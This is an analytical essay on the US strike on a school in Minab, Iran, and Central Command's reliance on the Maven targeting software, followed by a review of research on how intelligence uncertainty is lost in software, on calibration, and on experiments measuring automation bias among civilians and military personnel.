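Iran shut down its internet, which made independent checking difficult. Some of the disagreement over the death toll may also come from a figure changing meaning as it was repeated. In March, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that at least 168 people had died, more than 100 of them under 12. By July, the same number was circulating as the number of children killed. The lower figures seem safer, partly because one comes with a breakdown. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها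 به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, an Iranian report, quotes an American congressman's list of 156 dead that includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents who had come to fetch their children.

### The warning that staff expected

Officials close to the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. It is unclear why they expected this.

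If staff left the Minab record unchecked because Maven showed no warning, they made an error of omission, like a pilot who misses a problem because no alarm sounded. Approving the site was also an error of commission, but the missing alert would help explain why nobody questioned the recommendation.

The staff could have learned very little from the absence of a warning. Maven could not compare the target record with the 2019 note if the note was in a tool with no link to the database. Maven did have access to satellite imagery, but according to Albergotti, the military's AI was mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was a fixed site that people had identified long before.

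CNN's reporting complicates this explanation. Three people told the network that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that senior commanders disregarded those alerts. Two said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. A commander who sees a warning and overrides it to save time has not made an error of omission, and "automation bias" is probably the wrong name for that decision.

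Both accounts could be true. Commanders may have seen warnings that more junior staff did not, or the alerts may have been in a different system from the one the staff were relying on. Published reports do not establish whether the target-development platform was part of Maven. Nor has anyone shown publicly that a specific person skipped a check on the school because Maven raised no alert. The officials described a general expectation among some staff, which makes an error of omission plausible at Minab but does not prove one.

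It is also unclear how much time the staff had to check the target. Anyone who searched could have found evidence against it, but if the staff had no time to search, the objection that Jovchevski and colleagues raised about Lavender applies here too. The schedule called for striking more than 1,000 targets in a day, so whoever set it bears some of the responsibility.

### Who was to blame

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed human analysts. They believed the analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have prevented it.

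The article is persuasive about where the error began, but less so as a defence of how Central Command used its software. Staff can inherit a bad record from human analysts and then fail to check it because they trust a computer. Software that could have caught the mistake helps only if someone has set it up to check. The article also appeared on 18 March, before officials from the inquiry had described over-reliance on Maven.

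Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has an obvious interest in giving this answer, and military officials have an interest in sharing the blame with a contractor. But assigning responsibility by contract gives little protection against errors in the data if the officers approving targets believe that the software is checking their intelligence.

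Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme the system is named after, blamed the command and said there was no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. On this view, the shortage of skilled targeting staff began well before the cuts of 2025 and the rush of February 2026.

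Just Security also raises the possibility that a system like Maven gave the old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence". Nobody has published what the staff saw on their screens, so it is unclear whether the recommendation looked more certain than the record behind it.

### The inquiries and the withheld report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but President Trump blamed Iran. In *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, Lowell traces Trump's claim to an early American assessment that the missile was Iranian, which officials dismissed almost immediately. In March Trump said Iran might have Tomahawks, though no American official has offered evidence for this. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had found the United States responsible.

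The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, but did not order the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished two stages of damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to carry out the third. An American official said the formal investigation was meant to replace it. One of Cohen's sources said leaders feared repeating the previous year's embarrassment over the agency's assessment of Iran's nuclear sites.

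If that source is right, the dispute that preceded Kruse's dismissal discouraged leaders from asking for intelligence that might embarrass them. One unnamed source is weak evidence of motive, but the missing review mattered in practice because American commanders were still striking Iran, and Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews.

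The United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion than the preliminary American inquiry. It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike and another American attack on the same day amounted to war crimes. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Mehr, the other attack hit a sports complex. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes a strike that day on a primary school and sports hall in Lamerd, but Central Command denies carrying it out.

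The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab. Officials have repeated that the country does not target civilians. In July Trump conceded that old intelligence or a mistake might have been to blame, but he doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

Lawyers who agree that the strike was unlawful may still disagree about whether it was a war crime. Just Security, relying on the preliminary inquiry, argues that failing to verify the target would itself break the law of war, but that a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. An error caused by old database entries would fall well short of that standard, and dereliction of duty under American military law would be a more realistic charge. It also argues that commanders are unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates'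 mistakes unless they had specific warning that the building was misclassified. The alerts that CNN later described make the commanders' position worse, but they concerned the age of the records and did not warn that the building was a school.

Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An American official told CNN that the report had since been delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, however, sources told Bloomberg that Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30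 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also sought to force its release.

By late November the Pentagon still described the Minab investigation as unfinished, according to Mehr. Massie, a Republican congressman, had by then introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, accusing him of dismantling rules meant to protect civilians. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the Army briefed families that month on its inquiry into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. The Army had not made that report public either.

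### Palantir's changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven close to one that some staff had thought it already had. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. It has reportedly caught some anomalies. There are no public figures on how many it misses or how often it raises false alarms.

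The value of the change depends on which sources the software can use. If it only rechecks the same target record, it may flag an old entry but not detect that the building is now a school. Detecting that would require current imagery, a business listing or the analyst's note from 2019. Staff also now have reason to expect a warning when the intelligence is bad, so they may be even less likely to check a target when no warning appears.

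## How doubtful inputs become confident outputs

The analyst who handles an intelligence report usually has some idea of how far to trust it, and may know that the source has lied before or that nobody else has reported the same thing. Much of that knowledge can disappear before a commander sees the result, which may then look more certain than any of the reports behind it. This can happen even when the software is not faulty. It may have no field for recording doubt, or it may correctly combine several reports that all came from the same person.

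### Source grades and how software loses them

NATO forces grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. The scale is often called the Admiralty Code.

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
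| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter for the source and the number for the information are separate because a reliable source can pass on a false report. An agent with a record of accurate reports might repeat a rumour that conflicts with everything else the service knows, and that report would be graded B5. A stranger whose claim matches several other reports might get an F1. F and 6 mean only that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, so they are not the worst grades. A programmer who converted the letters to the numbers 1 to 6 and averaged them would make an unknown source look worse than one with a record of false reports.

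The scale attaches no probabilities to the grades, and analysts do not apply them consistently, so they are hard to use in software that works with numbers. If developers leave the grades out when they merge data from several agencies, the new record may contain only a type of weapon, a place and a date. The software then gives a report graded A2 the same weight as one graded E4. If an agency later decides that its source was lying, the merged record has no grade to change.

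Doubt can also disappear between one stage of analysis and the next. Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability to each of three conclusions, one per stage: that an object is a rocket launcher, that a radio signal came from it, and that the signal belongs to a particular unit. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all three conclusions are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, but a screen that displays only the last stage's figure would show 90%.

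An officer who plotted reports on a map by hand would have seen which ones were doubtful. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that with AI, machines do much more of the sorting and correlating, while people interpret the resulting picture and judge the risks. People who did not assemble the picture are less likely to know which parts of it are weak.

Some loss of detail is deliberate. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how British intelligence should explain uncertainty to ministers and senior officials when AI has contributed to an assessment. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned it from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials, and ran an exercise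 with 16 senior officials.

Hughes and colleagues use the term "dimensionality reduction" for the way technical doubt is simplified before it reaches a minister. An analyst may start with the source of a model's training data, the model's precision (the share of its alerts that are right) and its recall (the share of real cases that it finds). They propose that the analyst condense such measures into two, accuracy and historic consistency, and then into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help the analyst choose the wording of the assessment.

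Ministers have little time, and one participant thought a report had "gone wrong" if reading it took any skill. But different problems can produce the same rating. For example, an analyst might give a middling rating both to a model that has been right 95% of the time but has never been used on the country in question, and to one that has been right 75% of the time everywhere, including that country. A minister ought to ask different questions about each. Hughes and colleagues would keep the technical detail available on request, which helps readers who know there is something to ask about.

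British analysts report how likely something is separately from how strong the evidence is, while a machine's percentage can merge the two. They use the standard terms of the Probability Yardstick for likelihood and a separate confidence rating for the evidence. A 50% chance may reflect a large body of evidence that points both ways, or almost no evidence. A commander might reasonably act in the first case and order more reconnaissance in the second.

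### One source counted three times

Suppose three allied services each report that a militia has moved rockets into a town. How much the second and third reports should add depends on where they came from. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer most simply in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance that the rockets are there at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and each report on its own has a likelihood ratio of 4.

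| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 1/4 × 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent reports | 1/4 × 4 × 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent reports | 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three reports that repeat one source | 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The ratio falls to 1 in the last row because the analyst already has the first report. If the second service copied its information from the first, its report would have appeared whether or not the rockets were in the town, so it adds no evidence. A system that treats all three as independent will display 94% when the right answer is 50%. Over many such cases, about half of its near-certain claims would be false.

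Real reports often fall between these extremes. The second and third services may have started from the same informant but added some evidence of their own, such as a blurred photograph. If that raised each of their ratios from 1 to 1.5, the probability would be 69%. Calculating this requires knowing where each report's information came from. Services often hide a source's identity when they share a report, with good reason, but the recipient may then be unable to tell that two reports came from the same person.

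Even without software, repetition made the evidence from Curveball look stronger than it was. Grading can make this problem worse, because an analyst who mistakes a copy for confirmation may raise the information's grade to 1. Software could help by finding reports with matching details or wording, and participants in the CETaS study suggested using AI to corroborate sources and flag unusual reporting. But a search for matches would miss a thoroughly rewritten copy, which a language model can produce in seconds.

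AI also creates new ways for evidence to be repeated. Hughes and colleagues warn that one model's output can become another's input, and that a biased model can influence which data an agency collects next. The new data share the bias, so the model's confidence in its predictions rises. Something similar could happen if an analyst files an AI summary in a shared database. A later search might retrieve both the summary and the original report and count them as two sources.

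### Confidence scores when conditions change

A system can count every source correctly and still show a misleading score, because its scores are based on earlier data that may not match current conditions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper also cites models of shopping and traffic that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Users can't always tell when a system is getting worse.

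The score can become wrong even if the software recognises each object as well as before. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of tanks correctly and mistakes 10% of other vehicles for tanks. Its developers test it on 100 vehicles, half of them tanks. It labels 45 tanks and 5 other vehicles as tanks, so 90% of its tank labels are right, and the developers set the display to show 90%. An army then uses it in an area where only 10 vehicles in 100 are tanks. There it labels 9 tanks and 9 other vehicles as tanks, so the display still shows 90% even though half of its tank labels are wrong.

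Researchers often measure this kind of mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The classifier gives every tank label 90% confidence, so the labels form a single group. The calibration error for that group is 0 on the developers' test and 0.4 in the field.

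Calculating the second number requires finding out what the 18 vehicles really were. A retailer learns within days whether a sales forecast was right, but an intelligence service may wait years for the answer or never get it, so a system can stay badly calibrated for a long time without anyone noticing. This is probably common to some degree, because Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models degraded over time as new data moved away from the training data, though that figure doesn't show how much worse they became.

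Better data would not remove every doubt. Probasco and colleagues object to a Russian claim that AI could eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation. Someone who tosses a fair coin thousands of times can become almost certain that heads comes up half the time, but still can't predict the next toss. An enemy commander's next move is partly uncertain in the same way, and the commander may also change plans to be unpredictable. A forecast of 83% looks more exact than "likely", but the evidence may not support that precision. Probasco and colleagues note that researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models other than those that rely on physics.

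### When the machine and the reviewer use the same record

Armed forces usually answer such worries by having a person review the output. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer can catch errors that the machine missed. An illustrative calculation makes the point, with

errors remaining = N × e × (1 − m) × (1 − r)

where N is the number of records, e is the share that are wrong, m is the share of those errors that the machine catches, and r is the share of the rest that the reviewer catches.

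If 3% of 1,000 target records are wrong, there are 30 errors. If the machine catches half of them, 15 remain. An independent reviewer who catches 60% of those leaves 6. But if the reviewer comes to rely on the machine, looks less closely and catches only 10%, an average of 13.5 errors remain, more than twice as many.

A reviewer who worked without the machine and caught 60% of the original 30 errors would leave 12, fewer than the 13.5 left when both are used. With these numbers, adding the machine reduces errors only if the reviewer still catches more than 20% of the errors the machine misses. The machine would still save time, and an army might decide that this was worth the extra errors, but it could not claim that the second check had made its targeting safer.

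If the machine and the reviewer use the same stale record, m and r are both zero and all 30 errors remain. A legal review that relied on the old target record at Minab would have had this weakness.

The formula makes the problem look easier than it is. It leaves out false alarms, which take up reviewers' time and may lead them to ignore warnings. Also, r must be measured on the errors the machine missed, which may be the hardest ones for people too. A reviewer who catches 60% of all errors in a test might catch far fewer of these. An armed force would not discover this if it measured the machine and its reviewers separately.

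### How people judge a language model's confidence

Even a well-calibrated system has to convey its uncertainty to the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well language models do this. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from one of three models, with written explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability the model had assigned to each answer, which participants could not see.

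When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' hidden probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the standard explanations had more confidence in the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it did not reach the reader.

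In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants believed longer explanations more but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". In the subset of cases where the wording matched the model's hidden probability, participants' estimates were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because most lacked the specialist knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

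An intelligence analyst should do better on a familiar subject, and the models in the experiment are now old. Still, length alone made people more confident, which is worrying because a language model can turn one thin report into a page of fluent analysis. CSET warns that such models may also invent a justification for a wrong answer. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote in *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) that it was still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information these models produce.

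Wording the output to match the model's probability would do less to expose a false document. If an analyst asks a model what a report claims, the model may assign a high probability to an accurate answer even though the claim is false, because the probability measures how well the answer fits the text. The model can flag the claim as doubtful only if it also has documents that contradict the report.

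Language models also have difficulty with reports about what someone believes. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* describes a study that put 13,000 questions to 24 language models. The newest models were more than 90% reliable at judging whether a factual statement was true, but struggled when a sentence began with "I believe that". Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models may fail to acknowledge a user's incorrect belief.

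Intelligence reports contain many statements such as "the general believes that NATO will attack". A report of that belief can be accurate and important even if NATO has no such plan. A summary would lose what the general believes if it turned the report into a forecast of an attack or left it out as false. The risk may be smaller than the results for "I believe that" suggest, because the models in the study handled statements about a third person's beliefs far more accurately. But the study did not test how they weigh conflicting documents, so it doesn't show how often summaries would make these errors.

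### When the AI shows a probability

Giving people a number instead of prose solves only part of the problem. In an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement, they saw the probability that it was true according to GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be well calibrated and told participants so. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

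People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%), but the results differed widely between cases. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own research helped. When the AI's figure was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Yet people also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's figure was 100% than when it was 50%.

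Participants thus underused good advice and made less effort when the advice was confident. One person can do both, for example by searching quickly, finding a weak clue and preferring it to the AI's figure. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to their own information. The drop in effort only slightly reduced the quality of that information.

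In this experiment, accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases in which it was confident and people, who could see the AI's probability, decided the rest. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the result with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. People would still receive some cases, but the combined system would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

This is a good argument for more automation in fact-checking, but it depends on the AI's probabilities being right. The researchers had almost 42,000 statements with known answers to calibrate them against. A military command has no comparable set for its target records, and the records most in need of checking may be ones to which the system assigns high confidence. A building that analysts had classified as military for years could easily be among them, and under the arrangement that worked best for Wikipedia statements,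 nobody would check it again.

### Overconfidence among officials

Officials also misjudge their own certainty. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges and schools in NATO countries. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some asked for forecasts.

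Statements that the officials thought were 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time. The officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, since about a third of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Even when they gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored each person with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

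Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so a lower score is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled its benefit.

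The officials also tended to believe whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind the sum averaged 110%.

This finding may matter for the design of targeting software. A recommendation presents an officer with a single claim, for example that a building is a military headquarters. If officers react as Friedman's participants did, they will think of reasons for the claim more easily than reasons against it. A screen that also listed the chance that the building was a school or a clinic would at least prompt them to consider those possibilities. Friedman gives analysts similar advice, using Iraq's aluminium tubes as his example. In 2002 American analysts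 concentrated on whether the tubes were for enriching uranium, when Iraq was using them to build conventional rockets.

A small amount of training helped. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better). Almost all the improvement came from greater caution. The trained group still did worse on average than people who answered 50% every time. Each person took the survey only once, so the benefit may not last.

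Friedman's surveys measure quick judgements, and officials would take more care over a real decision. He cites a study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were too cautious. Careful written assessments may therefore be less overconfident than the surveys suggest. But an officer who has to approve a target quickly probably judges more like Friedman's participants than like the Canadian analysts.

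The senior officials in the CETaS exercise treated AI with much more suspicion. The researchers gave them a fictional threat to an election and the output of an imaginary machine-learning system. The officials examined this evidence more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI to detect events more than to explain them, and did not think its output alone justified high-stakes action. One said they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". The officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The study also did not cover tampering by an opponent.

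The officials also wanted other intelligence to corroborate the AI's findings. That is sensible, but the other intelligence has to come from a different source than the AI's data. If both came from the same informant, a minister reassured by a human report will mistake one source for two.

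## Experiments on following wrong machine advice

A simple way to measure reliance on a machine is to ask people for an answer, show them the machine's answer, and see whether they change their minds. Researchers have done this with civilians and West Point cadets, using a mock version of a job a junior soldier might do. Other researchers have shown trainees or serving personnel a simulated targeting screen and compared their decisions with and without AI. The results appear to conflict. In one experiment, most people reversed a decision about whether to kill when a robot disagreed at random, while in another, Israeli military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted human analysts.

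### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment, a 2022 survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The samples from Australia, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United States represented all adults, while those from China and Russia covered only people in cities. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether military aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy.

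After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer and then usually saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so even the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than chance.

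People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1 by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their statistical model predicted that after AI advice, people with the lowest score would switch 20% of the time, people with some background 25%, and people with the highest score 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

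The rise and fall come from a regression in which the log-odds of switching change with the background score B by

1.289B − 1.547B²

This expression peaks at B = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, while the average participant scored 0.23. The unadjusted switching rates peaked at a much lower score, close to the average. The curve is also less certain at high scores than it looks. The coefficients imply that the 16% applies to a score of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, where the same formula gives about 19%, nearly the rate for people with no background. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about experts.

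A high switching rate is also not the same as automation bias, because it includes people who corrected a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn's appendix offers better evidence about judgement. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with little AI background improved their answer in only about half of the scored switches, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background.

Many participants also had little reason to prefer their own answer. In practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to listen to an adviser they are told has been thoroughly tested. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time on AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

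### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were taking a compulsory international relations course and received a little course credit for participating. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

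For their main comparison, Kahn and colleagues used only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to determine the correct answer. Someone who switched to a wrong answer in these rounds was therefore ignoring evidence on the screen.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all rounds | 9.0% (143) | 3.9% (20) |
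| Rejected right advice, share of all rounds | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most useful for judging automation bias. The 9.0% and 3.9% look low partly because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it almost one time in five and the cadets about one time in twelve. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. The cadets' rate is imprecise because it is based on only 20 mistakes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%. The public's interval runs from 15.0% to 21.3%, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

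The rates for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but judging by the totals, they seem to have included the other rounds as well. If 702 people each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, they would have received it in roughly 1,580 rounds, almost the number in the table. If the advice was right in half of those rounds, 718 rejections would mean that the public refused good advice nine times out of ten. More likely, many of these people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's own answer.

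To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that participants' first answers were as accurate as during practice, when the public got 52% right and the cadets 77%. The public would have started with a wrong answer in about 380 of the rounds with right advice, and they accepted the advice in about 80 of these, or a fifth. The cadets would have started wrong in about 60 rounds and accepted the advice in about 30, or half. These numbers are uncertain, because the paper does not give the exact number of rounds with right advice and the aircraft were harder to see than during practice. Still, the finding that cadets rejected good advice as often as civilians may come from counting people who already agreed with it.

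Kahn and colleagues also report two sets of switching rates. In their summary statistics, the public changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice and the cadets in 14%. In their comparison of adviser types, the overall rates are 11.6% and 6.5%. The paper does not explain why the second set is about half the first, though the second may count only some kinds of change. The cadets switched roughly 40% less often than the public on either measure. Both sets include changes that corrected a mistake, so neither is a rate of automation bias.

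In the lower set of figures, cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when its testing was described as unfinished. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

West Point tries to teach cadets to pay attention to testing, which is a good habit. It did not help them in this experiment because the researchers had chosen right and wrong advice at random, regardless of the description. Similarly, an officer who knows that a real targeting system passed its tests may give its recommendations extra weight, even though the tests do not show whether last month's intelligence is still accurate.

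The comparison cannot show that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, and a person who can identify the aircraft needs less advice. Adjusting for scores in the five practice rounds helps, but those scores are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in nationality and sex. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43% male, while the cadets were 72% male.

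The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and because most people's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. But they accept that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI is partly due to the later date. A survey of civilians in 2025 would have separated the effect of West Point from that of three more years of AI in daily life.

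The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told the publication that the cadets' preparation was "probably not representative of the average military right now", so serving personnel might have done worse even if training does help.

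### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, used a task much closer to the decisions that worry critics of military AI. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

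In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

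The result matters because the participants were military personnel deciding whether to attack. Much of the legal and ethical writing on these systems assumes that officers will defer to the machine, and Shereshevsky is right that few of those writers have tested that assumption. An officer who expects a strike to kill civilians may want a person to have judged the intelligence, or may worry about having to defend a decision based on software.

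But a preference for human analysts does not show that officers reject enough bad recommendations from machines. Suppose half the targets proposed by people and half those proposed by AI are valid, and officers approve 80% of the human proposals and 70% of the AI ones. They trust the AI less, yet they approve at least 20 invalid targets for every 100 it proposes. To measure automation bias, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong and how often participants approved them.

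For the same reason, the effect of the explanations is ambiguous. According to the abstract, they reduced aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. If the system is right, an officer who understands its reasons will reject fewer good targets, but if its data are old, a detailed account of those data could make a bad target more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues found that civilians can believe a longer explanation more without judging it any better. Officers might be more careful, especially if the explanation included the date and source of each report.

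The Israeli finding also seems hard to reconcile with reports that analysts using Lavender approved names within seconds. The difference may be because people in an experiment have no backlog of targets or commander waiting for the next one, and they know that researchers will see their answers. The experiment is good evidence that Israeli personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's intelligence to a person's, but weaker evidence about what they would do late in a shift with several hundred names left to review.

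### The Australian shooting simulation

In August and September 2024, researchers funded by the Australian Army tested whether AI labels on a video would change a decision to shoot. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the experiment with 81 trainee officers from all three services. Each trainee played the operator of a remote weapon protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared in every clip, and the trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent.

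The stranger carried a gun in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing or sex. Some clips had boxes and labels like those object-recognition software produces, and the labels could be right or wrong. Other clips had no labels.

Neither accurate nor inaccurate labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the correct decision. The trainees therefore avoided automation bias but also gained nothing from accurate information. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied mostly on what they could see for themselves.

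In one set of clips, a person came out of a cabin holding either a rifle or a camera. In the higher-resolution version, the published coefficients imply that trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera, meaning they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label on the camera should have helped, yet the model showed no effect from correct labels.

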